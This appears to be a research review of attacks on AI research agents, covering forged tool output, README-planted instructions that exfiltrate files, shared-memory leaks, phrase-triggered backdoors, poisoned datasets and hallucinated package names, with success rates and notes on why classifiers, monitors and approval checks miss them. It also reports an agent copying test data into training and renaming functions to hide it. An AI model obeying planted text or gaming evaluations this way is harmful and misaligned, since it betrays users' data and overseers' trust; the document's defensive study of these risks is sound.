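- Agent data injection: LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

In the first line, the model behaves almost as if the attacker's text came from the user, and in the second, almost as if it came from the tool.

The attack resembles SQL injection, but escaping, the usual remedy, works less well here. Escaping marks the punctuation in untrusted text so that a parser treats it as plain text, but a language model interprets structure loosely and may still treat the marked punctuation as part of the data's structure. Across six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks on data in JSON, a common format for tool output, produced the attacker's false value. On simplified web pages, the range was 33.3% to 100%.

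The researchers then added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and ran them on an agent using GPT-5.2. With no added defence, 49.1% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% for ordinary planted instructions. They also got Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to run a stranger's command by forging a comment from a project's maintainer.

Defences that look for instructions can miss these attacks because the planted text does not resemble an attempt to take over the agent. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that screens incoming text, flagged 326 of the 935 ordinary attacks and none of the 108 new ones. LlamaFirewall AlignmentCheck uses a model to judge whether the agent's actions fit the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 because the agent was still doing the user's task, though with false information. It referred the other 14 to a human but gave the right reason for only one.

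Human approval has a similar weakness. The agent uses the forged facts to explain its proposed command, so the command will seem sensible to a user who reads only the explanation.

Adding an unpredictable suffix to each field name cut the attacks' success rate to 28.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 83.3% of its tasks with the suffixes and 86.5% without them. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in a sum. The strictest version of CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 36.5% of tasks.

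Research agents often work with lists, such as finished jobs or rows of results. In the running example, a free-text cell in the CSV file could imitate several extra rows. If the agent printed the file and counted the rows by reading them, it might include the fake ones, while a script that parsed the file properly would not. Counting with code therefore blocks this form of the attack. Code helps less with a job log, which often has no fixed structure to parse. Text planted in the log could imitate the scheduler's report that a job had finished normally, and the agent might then skip a check.

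### Results on newer models

Gray Swan has continued its contests and built a benchmark from them, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks selected because they worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives the chance that an attacker finds a working attack within a set number of attempts. For Fable 5.1, this was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. In coding scenarios, it was 0.3% with 15 attempts, without protections specific to prompt injection. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant of the other developers' models, at 9.2% with 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

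These figures are much lower than those for the 2025 Claude models, but Gray Swan collected the attacks from people who were not trying to beat Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in the contests, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it does not show how Fable 5.1 would perform against people attacking it directly. Safety classifiers also passed about half of the coding runs to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the coding figure describes the product people use more than Fable 5.1 alone. The success rate was about the same whichever model answered.

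Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Its system card, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews, again covers prompt injection.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Test | Who wrote the attacks | What the agent worked with | Repetition | Reports completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, with Choi and colleagues' additions | Researchers, in advance | Simulated applications | One run per case | Yes |
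| 2026 competition | 464 people, revising as they went | Simulated tools, copied repositories, test web pages | Many attempts, each judged once | No |
| LogJack | One researcher, in advance | Real cloud logs, intercepted commands | Five runs per entry | No |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September 2026 | Contest participants, attacking other models | Coding, tool and graphical scenarios | Up to 15 attempts | No |

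The attack success rate for the same model can vary about tenfold with the quality of the attack. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of all attempts in the competition, and the reused successful attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 4.7% for a single "very strong" attack from another Gray Swan benchmark.

The setting matters as much. In Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time in a graphical interface without safeguards. The same model ran commands planted in logs in 8.8% of Shah's active runs. A laboratory could therefore learn little from the coding result about how the model handles logs.

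Simulated tools let researchers repeat a dangerous test safely, but they leave out much of what a real shell does. On a cluster, a planted command might fail for lack of permission, and the agent might then look for another way to run it. LogJack stops at the first dangerous command, so it can't record what would have happened next. Choi and colleagues' demonstrations on commercial coding agents came closer to ordinary use. They show that an attack can work, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed. Experiments in which planted READMEs contain instructions to leak files or redirect installs are also closer to a research agent's work.

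*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared how four benchmarks ranked the same twelve models and found almost no agreement (Kendall's W was 0.10, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings). The benchmarks covered harmful requests and misaligned goals as well as injection, so some disagreement was likely. The result is still a reason not to treat a general safety score as a measure of resistance to injection.

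All of these tests also end within a single session. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that persist across sessions, such as text planted in a shared folder for an agent to read later.

### How a low rate accumulates

A research agent may read hundreds of files in a week, so a low rate per document can still add up. If *p* is the chance that one planted document hijacks the agent, and the agent reads *n* of them, the chance of at least one hijacking is

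P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Chance per planted document | 10 documents | 100 documents | 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 2.5% | 22.4% | 92.0% | almost 100% |

The 0.1% row corresponds roughly to Fable 5.1 on the September benchmark, the 0.5% row to Opus 4.5 in the competition, and the 2.5% row to the competition's average coding rate.

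The formula assumes that the outcomes are independent, so one document's failure does not change the chance that the next will work. Tests with repeated attempts can show whether this holds. The prediction below uses each model's rate for a single attempt.

| Model | Attempts | Measured | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
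| Fable 5 | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Opus 5 | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder and the others from Anthropic. The formula's prediction is close at 10 attempts but far too high at 100, probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others are so hard that repeated attempts keep failing. Planting the same text in 100 repositories would probably also fall short of the prediction, since a model that ignores the text once is likely to ignore it again. Varied attacks by different people would be closer to independent. An attacker who learned from each failure could do better than the formula predicts.

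The same reasoning applies to a perfect score. In the earlier tests of Claude Code, none of 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts are treated as one independent sample, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% per attempt, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who planted 100 documents would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one success.

Most documents an agent reads contain no attack, so *n* is much smaller than the number of files it opens. If 1% of 1,000 documents carried planted text and each of those had a 0.5% chance of hijacking the agent, the chance of at least one hijacking would be about 5%. The 1% is invented, because Zheng and colleagues' figures for exposure on Harvard's cluster do not include a count of attacks.

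## Experiments on agents leaking private files and data

Data leakage means two things in research computing. In security, it means that private data leaves where it is supposed to stay, as when an agent copies patient records to a stranger's server. In machine learning, it means that information from the test data gets into a model's training and makes the model look better than it is. This is usually called train-test leakage.

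Train-test leakage can happen without an attacker. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and one GPU to raise a small language model's score on a benchmark, and told them not to train on the test data. An automated judge flagged 23 cases of contaminated training data across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 was responsible for 12 of them, in 84 runs. In one case it renamed functions copied from the test, which made the copying harder to spot. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6-astra in September 2026 on a related error, in which a model that predicts hospital deaths at admission uses information recorded later. GPT-6-astra made the error in all 10 runs when the instructions didn't mention the time of prediction, and in none of 10 when they ruled out later information.

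### Instructions planted in README files

An agent that sets up a project has to follow the project's README, so an instruction planted there can look like part of the setup. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such an instruction makes an agent leak a private file. Its benchmark, ReadSecBench, has 500 READMEs from real GitHub projects, 100 for each of Python, Java, JavaScript, C and C++. One person added an instruction to the setup or requirements section of each README, and two others judged whether it looked plausible there.

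Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Computer Use agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The agent had a terminal, access to files and an open network connection. An attack counted as successful only if the right file reached an outside server run by the researchers. Attacks succeeded in up to 85% of runs.

Direct orders worked best. When the text only suggested a backup, the agent refused more often and, according to its logs, tended to skip the step as optional. Requests on behalf of the team or in the name of company policy fell in between. Where the instruction appeared in the README made little difference.

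The researchers also moved the instruction from the README to a page up to five links away. The table gives successes out of seven runs for three of the seven things they asked the agent to do.

| Planted request | In the README | 1 link away | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the file through an application | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy the file to a server with a shell command | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
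| Email the file | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With seven runs per cell, a difference of one success means little, but the gap between email and the other two requests is too large to dismiss. Refusals also rose for email. Kao and colleagues think models have learned to treat messages to people as risky, but not file operations that have the same effect. They also suggest letting agents follow at most one level of links. This limit would not have helped much here, because for all seven requests an instruction one link away from the README succeeded at least as often as one in the README itself.

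The evidence on other models is weaker. In a simulation, Kao and colleagues gave 150 READMEs to each of GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Gemini 2.5 model, and counted a success when the model called a function that would have leaked data. The models did so in 46% to 79% of cases, but no file left the machine, so these rates are not comparable with the 85%.

### Human readers and automated detectors

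Fifteen people, mostly graduate students at one European university, each reviewed three of the altered READMEs. None identified the planted instruction as suspicious. In 53% of the 45 reviews they noticed nothing odd, and in 40% they complained only about grammar or unnatural phrasing. In the rest, they vaguely sensed that something was inappropriate but did not locate it.

The researchers had asked them to improve the README's clarity and had not mentioned security. The result is a fair guide to what a researcher would notice while skimming a README before handing it to an agent, but it does not show how well someone would spot an attack if they were looking for one.

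Some automated detectors did better. When asked only whether a README was safe, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 each flagged 90% of the files that contained a planted instruction and none of the clean ones. When the instruction was behind a link, they flagged 30% and 10% respectively. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind the agent, flagged 30% and none. A rule-based filter that looks for code flagged 90% of all files, including the clean ones, because ordinary installation guides contain many commands.

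Kao and colleagues conclude that no detector was reliable. That is true of the set as a whole, but GPT-4o did well on the README itself. The larger weakness is the linked page, because checking one file cannot cover a page the agent opens later.

### Results on newer models

No ReadSecBench results for 2026 models appear to be public. In the closest test, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (*Beyond the Payload*, August 2026) planted malicious code in the setup and test files of 20 real repositories. They placed a secret on the test machine and counted an attack as successful if the secret reached a dummy server. The agents could run commands without asking for approval.

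| Task given to Codex with GPT-5.4 | Runs in which the secret leaked |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

Reproducing a published analysis mostly means installing and running other people's code, so it resembles the two riskier tasks. Agents often opened the malicious file before running it. In the runs that Zhu and colleagues analysed most closely, agents asked to run tests read the file 72% of the time but warned the user in only 8% of runs, compared with 31% for agents asked to install code. The researchers attribute this difference to agents inspecting a setup file but treating a test file as something to execute.

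Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce leaks, often because the agent gave the warning after the code had run. Codex had the highest leak rates with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant.

Newer models detect some blatant malicious instructions. In *Bad Memory* (2026), GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, running in Codex, usually identified and deleted a planted instruction to send out a login key, which survived in 0% and 20% of cases respectively. But when a planted note was about installing a particular version of a package, GPT-5.2 copied it into the project's AGENTS.md file without flagging it.

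A model's resistance can also depend on how an attack is worded. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports that GPT-4o never disclosed its secret under the first set of wordings, but disclosed it every time under the most effective new ones, which made the leak look like a routine technical requirement. In *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*, Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rewording raised the attacks' success rate from 55.8% to 81.4% on 43 cases, which they chose because the new wordings did well on them. Not all of the attacks aimed to steal data. A low leak rate on a benchmark with fixed wordings may therefore not hold against an attacker who tries several.

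### How data gets out

If the agent in the running example has read a table of unpublished measurements, the table can leave the cluster by four routes. Egress control, which limits where a program may send data over the network, works well against only one of them.

| Route | What happens | Can egress control stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct upload | The agent runs a command that sends the table to the attacker's server | Yes, if programs can reach only approved addresses |
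| Generated file or commit | The agent writes the table into a file, log or commit, which ends up where the attacker can read it | Only if it blocks the transfer to the outside site; it has no effect on a shared disk |
| Request to an approved service | The agent puts the table into a search, an online document or an email | Partly, because the service's address is on the approved list |
| Traffic to the model provider | The agent prints the table, and the harness includes it in the next prompt | No, unless the site blocks the provider and so the agent |

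In one of Kao and colleagues' tests, the agent OpenDevin fully followed the attacker's instructions, finding the private file and running the correct command to copy it out. The direct upload failed only because the agent's sandbox allowed no outgoing traffic. The same restriction would apply to a compromised package that tries to send out stolen credentials.

Network records can also help detect uploads. In *Silent Egress* (2026), planted text in a web page made an agent using the small model qwen2.5:7b contact the attacker's server in almost 90% of runs. The agent never did so in 120 runs with clean pages. An unfamiliar address was a reliable sign of attack in that simple setting, but it would be a weaker sign on a cluster, where agents download software from many places.

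An agent can leak private data by pushing a commit to a site that it needs for its work. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) recounts a 2025 demonstration by the company Invariant Labs, in which a developer asked an assistant to check a project's open issues on GitHub. One issue contained planted instructions, and the assistant published data from the developer's private repository. A network rule that lets an agent clone from GitHub usually lets it push there as well. Giving the agent read-only access to GitHub would help more, as would leaving the push to the researcher. An agent can also leak data without using the network, by writing it to a directory that other users can read.

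Agents can also leak data through approved services. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) describes an agent that read a blog post containing an instruction in white text on a white background, retrieved confidential company data and sent it to the attacker through its web search tool. If such a tool runs on a vendor's computers, the cluster's firewall can't block the attacker's address because the cluster connects only to the vendor, so the tool itself has to limit which addresses it opens. Limiting addresses doesn't help if an agent gives the wrong person access to an online document, because the document's address is legitimate.

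Private data can reach the model provider without an attacker, because whatever the agent prints goes to the company that runs the model. Preventing this means keeping private files out of the agent's reach or running the model locally. Bao and colleagues used local models on records of 1.94 million admissions from 14 Chinese hospitals. They ran every analysis inside the hospitals' own computing environments and released only aggregate results. One of the models had 14 billion parameters, so a site that runs models locally may have to accept a less capable agent.

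### Leakage through shared memory

Agents increasingly keep notes between sessions, and a research group may share one set. Bhattarai and Vu (2026) describe in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* how these shared notes could expose unpublished work.

In their example, one user runs crystallography experiments with the group's agent. The agent learns the user's preferred methods and parameters and saves them in a shared "playbook" to speed up later work. The parameters hint at what the user is studying. Another user later asks what the group has been doing, and the agent summarises the playbook, including the first user's unpublished research direction. Nobody planted an instruction and no file left the system, so neither injection defences nor egress control would have helped.

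Bhattarai and Vu reasoned through this example without building the agent or measuring how often it would reveal such information. They propose labeling stored information to limit where it may go.

In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would use other people's logins in a simulated set of apps. They gave agents a shared memory of 763 past logins from many users. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the memory returned someone else's login, but the agents rarely used it. When the researchers removed the user's own login and presented another person's as the user's, seven agents used it in 80% to 94% of runs. Naming the owner in each entry cut misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1.

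Shared memory may be less safe for research plans than these results suggest it is for logins. A stranger's login does little harm until the agent uses it, but an unpublished idea leaks as soon as it appears in a reply. Recording who owns the information may also help less with research plans, because the second user in the crystallography example asked what other people were doing.

*Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a test closer to that situation. The researchers leave private facts in ordinary-looking files, such as a half-completed loan application, and check whether those facts reach another user's memory. The privacy labels come from survey answers, so the same kind of fact can be private for one user and not for another.

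### Clinical, genomic and unpublished data

The rates at which agents leak data after reading planted instructions come from software tasks and simulated office work. No published test appears to measure how often agents leak real patient records, genomic data or unpublished results this way.

The nearest clinical experiment involves a different attack, in which the attacker alters the model itself. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), researchers trained three open models to send out a user's stored information whenever certain phrases came up. The phrases triggered this behaviour more than 94% of the time in medical, education and streaming settings, though the user profiles were synthetic. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that imported clinical notes could carry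 planted instructions into a health-record system, but they do not test this. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists suitable test tasks for unpublished hypotheses as still missing.

The software results could overstate the risk for hospital data, since many hospitals restrict network access more tightly than the test machines did. But they could understate the risk for research data. The planted instruction that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 usually deleted in *Bad Memory* was a request for a login key, which is plainly secret. A table of unpublished measurements looks like any other CSV file, so the agent has little reason not to upload it unless the researcher or a label identifies it as private.

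## Experiments with poisoned datasets

Suppose the repository in the running example links to a dataset that has since moved. The agent searches for it by name, finds a copy on Kaggle, where anyone can publish data, and analyses it correctly. If an attacker has altered the copy, the agent will report a false result, probably that a sound paper failed to replicate, even though it read no malicious instructions. This attack differs from agent data injection, in which the attacker forges a tool's output, and from the hidden prompts that some authors have used to sway AI peer reviewers.

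Feng and Liu argue that for a research agent "the corpus is the input", so anyone who can add a paper, dataset or web page to what it searches can influence its results. In one example, an instruction planted in a dataset's README makes the agent leave out inconvenient rows. They cite other people's injection experiments to support the general threat, but report no measurements of their own on research corpora, and they acknowledge that their framework rests on observed practice and argument. The 2026 survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* also treats the open web as an attack surface, because attackers can publish pages designed to turn up in searches on a chosen topic.

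### How a few rows change a result

The numbers below are invented for illustration. A dataset contains one hiring study for each year from 2014 to 2021. Each study gives the callback gap, the difference in percentage points between the callback rates of majority and minority applicants. The last column shows the slope of a straight line fitted to the values.

| Version | 2014 to 2021 | 2022 to 2024 | Trend per year |
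|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5, 4, 6, 5, 5, 6, 4, 5 | no data | 0 |
| Three rows added | 5, 4, 6, 5, 5, 6, 4, 5 | 7, 8, 9 | +0.35 points |
| Three other rows added | 5, 4, 6, 5, 5, 6, 4, 5 | 3, 2, 1 | −0.35 points |
| Two values changed | 5, 4, 6, 5, 5, 6, **7, 8** | no data | +0.43 points |

Adding three rows to eight genuine values that show no trend makes the gap appear to widen, and the result passes a standard significance test (p ≈ 0.01). Adding three different rows produces an equally strong trend in the opposite direction. The regression is computed correctly every time. When the attacker only adds rows, the eight genuine values are unchanged, so someone who compared a few of them with the original would find no error.

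### The design of the 2026 study

Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested this attack on five topics. For each, they made two altered versions of a public dataset, one designed so that an analysis would reject a hypothesis the original supported and one designed to exaggerate the effect. They uploaded one version at a time to GitHub, Kaggle, Hugging Face or the Open Science Framework (OSF).

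| Topic and platform | What the original shows | What the researchers altered | "Reject" version | "Exaggerate" version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring discrimination (Kaggle) | A collection of studies up to 2021, with a steady callback gap | Added invented studies after 2021 | Gap widening since 2021 | Gap narrowing since 2021 |
| Fertility in the EU and UK (GitHub) | Our World in Data figures, with no strong link to immigration | Changed existing values | Rising immigration drives the fall in fertility | Falling immigration drives it |
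| Generative AI and motivation (OSF) | An experiment in which motivation fell once people lost access to the AI | Changed motivation scores | AI use raises motivation for the next task | AI use lowers it further |
| Traffic stops in Philadelphia (OSF) | Stanford Open Policing Project data to mid-2018, with a steady stop rate for Black drivers | Added invented stops up to 2024 | Rate falling since 2018 | Rate rising since 2018 |
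| Autonomous vehicles in California (Hugging Face) | State crash reports and a national record of fatal crashes, with raw counts that favour autonomous vehicles | Invented mileage figures, changed severity labels, added fatal crashes | Autonomous vehicles more likely to have moderate or major crashes | Less likely |

Every altered dataset came with a README that argued for the false conclusion. In the motivation dataset, the README also criticised the original study's methods and described improvements that never took place.

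The labels "reject" and "exaggerate" fit only two of the topics well. The original hiring, fertility and traffic data show no clear trend or link, so both versions contain a fabricated one.

One researcher altered the data, and another independently wrote three prompts for each topic, phrased as an honest scientist might phrase them. None of the prompts mentioned a dataset. The minimal prompt on hiring was "Perform scientific research on the recent state of discrimination in workplace hiring." The targeted prompt added some direction, such as asking for the three most common types of discrimination, and the critical prompt asked for a sceptical review of methods and earlier literature.

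The researchers gave the prompts to three agents: Codex (GPT-5.5), Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.7). They ran every combination five times, for a total of 450 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the runs, and its scores agreed well with one researcher's on a sample of 45 (Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### How often agents used the altered data

The agents downloaded the altered dataset in 84.2% of runs. In 49.6%, false results appeared in the statistics or the conclusion without any caveat or sign of doubt. In another 9.8%, they appeared with a caveat or partial doubt.

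| Agent | False result, no caveat | Agent flagged a problem with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.7) | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 31.3% | 11.3% |
| All runs | 49.6% | 6.0% |

The 6.0% amounts to 27 runs. The agent attributed the problem to an error in methods or reporting in 23 of them and recognised deliberate manipulation in only four. No repeat of the experiment on newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, appears to be public.

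The two versions succeeded about equally often (58.2% for "exaggerate" and 60.4% for "reject", including partial successes). In three topics, the agents only had to accept one of two invented trends where the original showed none, so Gyevnár and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say an attacker could produce any desired conclusion.

Critical prompts reduced the share of runs with a false conclusion from 61.3% to 26.7%, but they did not reliably make agents more suspicious. Part of the drop came from agents not downloading the dataset, sometimes because their search terms were too broad or too narrow. The prompts also changed the question agents had to answer. The critical hiring prompt was about how researchers define fairness, and an invented trend since 2021 has little bearing on that.

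Some agents described the altered dataset as more credible than its own README did. One said that the dataset came from a preregistered study, and another said that a peer-reviewed paper cited it. In some runs, an agent had both the original and the altered copy and questioned the original's methods.

Agents can do better when the damage is easier to see. *BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 in Codex identified corrupted input files in 7 of 10 bioinformatics tasks, though it wrongly used decoy files in 2 of 10. The comparison is loose because a corrupted file may look broken, whereas the altered datasets were meant to look plausible.

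### Why checks on commands miss the attack

A monitor that inspected the agent's commands would find nothing suspicious, because they consist of a search, a download from a well-known platform and a script that fits a regression. The same commands would give a correct answer on the original data. Sandboxes and egress control don't help either, because the agent stays inside its folder and contacts only permitted sites.

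Most of the defences that Feng and Liu propose, such as removing instruction-like text from retrieved documents, target instructions and would leave a false number in place. Their proposal to score sources by reputation comes closer to addressing false data. But they would use the score to decide how much weight to give a source's instructions, and agents could still find and cite low-trust sources.

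### Checks on the data

A checksum verifies a data file in the same way that the hashes in a lockfile verify packages. If the paper or repository in the running example records one, the agent can tell that the Kaggle copy differs, even if the attacker only added rows. The agents in the study had no checksum to compare against, because nobody had told them which dataset to use. An attacker can publish a valid checksum for an altered file, so the expected value has to come from the original source.

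**Comparing each copy with the original** would expose the changed fertility and motivation values. The hiring and traffic copies are harder to catch because the added rows look like an update. The agent would have to trace those rows, for example by searching for the invented hiring studies. It also needs a rule for which source to believe when two disagree. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied six data-analysis systems in *Data Agents Under Attack* and found that, without such a rule, an agent simply picks one source. An attacker's README can influence that choice, as it did when agents faulted the original data.

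Repeating the analysis on the same altered file gives the same wrong answer. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) studied the reverse case, in which the source table was intact but a tool returned a wrong result from it. On 34 numerical tasks, the wrong results cut the success rate from 100% to 32% for an agent using GPT-5.4-mini and from 100% to 68% for one using Claude Sonnet 4.6. An ordinary second attempt often recovered the right answer when only the first result was wrong, but when later results could be wrong too, agents sometimes checked and still adopted the false answer. A second dataset therefore helps only if someone else collected it, because two datasets that descend from the same altered copy will agree.

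To check provenance, the agent asks who collected the data, when and how, and whether the uploader of the copy had any connection with the collectors. Stars and download counts are weak evidence. Three of the four platforms in the study count downloads by the dataset's owner; GitHub is the exception.

Gyevnár and colleagues combined several of these ideas in an audit. The agent looked for papers that used the dataset, checked its popularity, searched for statistical anomalies, compared it with related datasets and considered whether someone had manipulated it. The researchers tested the audit in another 450 runs, against the minimal prompt and a "scientist persona" with instructions to be rigorous and critical.

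| | Minimal prompt | Persona | Persona and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the altered dataset | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| False result, with or without a caveat | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Agent flagged a problem with the data | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

The agents reported a false result without a caveat in none of the 150 runs with the audit, compared with 16.7% with the persona alone. The three agents missed different cases, so detection with the audit rose to 96% when the researchers counted a dataset as flagged if any agent flagged it. False alarms seemed rare. In three cases, the audit led to advice against using a genuine dataset because of real anomalies in it.

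These results are strong, but only for this set of forgeries. The best predictors of a high-risk verdict were statistical anomalies, such as impossible values, and comparison with other datasets. A careful attacker could avoid impossible values and plant a second dataset that agrees with the first. The same team made both the forgeries and the audit, and did not test the audit against an attacker who knew what it would check.

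Data publishers could make provenance easier to check. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, propose that Earth-science datasets carry a version, a checksum and a machine-readable history. They have not tested whether this would stop an attack, but an incident from their own work shows why it would help even when there is no attack. An agent lost access to one set of climate simulations partway through an analysis and substituted another. It logged the change correctly, but the result no longer described the same group of simulations.

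### Whether the attack could reach an industrial scale

Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that data poisoning could "industrialize" scientific fraud, because one altered dataset could mislead many honest scientists who have no contact with the attacker. Their repeated runs partly support this, since the same file misled different agents under different prompts. But the experiment made the file easier to find than it might be in practice.

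To keep false data off the public internet, the researchers stored it in private repositories. They gave the agents a tool that searched all four platforms, including these repositories, and made the private repositories look public. They also told the agents to use this tool before searching elsewhere. In a few checks without that instruction, the agents still looked for datasets, but their ordinary search tools could not have reached the private copies.

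On the open web, the altered copy would be among far more material than in the experiment, where about 59% of the runs that downloaded it ended in a false result with no caveat. If agents on the open web downloaded it in 1% of runs, a hypothetical figure, and then behaved the same way, about 0.6% of all runs would end like that. An attacker could raise the real share of runs that download the copy by inflating its download count or writing a description that matches common searches.

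The experiment also stopped at the agent's report, without testing whether a scientist would believe it or whether it would pass journal review. The study gives good evidence that these agents were easy to mislead once they had the file, but it does not measure how much fraud would follow. People already mass-produce papers from open data. Median Watch's *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop* estimates that for some open datasets, these papers outnumber legitimate ones by ten to one. Much of that work comes from paper mills, businesses that sell bogus papers, so its volume is weak evidence of how often honest scientists would be fooled.

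All five topics were also social questions with contested answers. Agents might resist a false result better in a field with firmer expectations about what the data should show, although non-specialists could find a forgery there harder to recognise.

### Whether people would have done better

The study had no human comparison group, but human researchers have also often accepted datasets of unknown origin. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two Kaggle datasets on stroke and diabetes that do not state when, where, why or how the data were collected. They found 125 studies that had built clinical prediction models from these datasets. There was evidence of clinical use for three of the models, and 86 review articles cited the models.

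The datasets had obvious warning signs. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, they contained thousands of duplicated patient records and very few missing values. Several papers named different sources for the stroke data, including clinics in Bangladesh and a consulting firm's health records. One author answered criticism by citing 25 other papers that had used the same dataset. By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the articles, according to QUT (2026), the university where Gibson works.

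Kaggle relies on uploaders to describe where their data came from. It did remove a third dataset, of facial images that supposedly showed stroke patients but included film stars. It did so on copyright grounds, months after researchers had flagged the dataset, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026).

The findings of Gibson and colleagues make it unwise to assume that a researcher would catch what the agent missed, especially if the researcher reads only the agent's summary. They don't provide a human detection rate to compare with the agents' 6%, because Gibson and colleagues counted the people who used the data but could not count those who looked at it and decided not to use it. They also did not show that anyone had falsified the data to support a particular conclusion.

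## Experiments on what agents install and reuse

An altered dataset can mislead an agent, but a malicious package can also run an attacker's code under the researcher's account. An agent may install such a package because it guessed the name or followed setup instructions that someone had changed.

### Package names that models invent

If the code in the running example fails because a Python module is missing, the agent has to work out which package supplies it. The module and package names can differ. For example, code that imports sklearn needs the scikit-learn package. A model that guesses may produce a plausible name that belongs to no package, an error researchers call package hallucination.

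In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often an earlier generation of models invented package names. They collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models, including GPT-4 and CodeLlama, and determined which packages the models named as necessary for each sample. They then compared the names with lists of every package on PyPI and on npm, the main index for JavaScript. Commercial models had invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models 21.7%. Altogether, the models invented 205,474 different names.

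Many of these errors recur, which makes them useful to an attacker. The researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package name and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%.

An attacker can ask popular models ordinary coding questions, note which packages in the answers don't exist, and publish malicious code under one of those names. Anyone who later gets the same suggestion and installs the package runs the attacker's code. This attack, often called slopsquatting, requires no contact with the victim, and anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm. Checking that a package exists doesn't help once the attacker has registered the name.

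In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes an early test by Bar Lanyado, who published a harmless package as huggingface-cli, a name invented by a language model, and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated mirrors and scanners also download packages, so the number of people who followed a model's advice may be far lower than 30,000.

Newer models still invent package names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran Spracklen and colleagues' prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 in April 2026. The models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they named, close to the rate for commercial models in 2024. The open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 invented 4.8%, more than both Claude models but close to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so one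 malicious package could reach users of several companies' models, although PyPI and npm block outsiders from registering some of those names.

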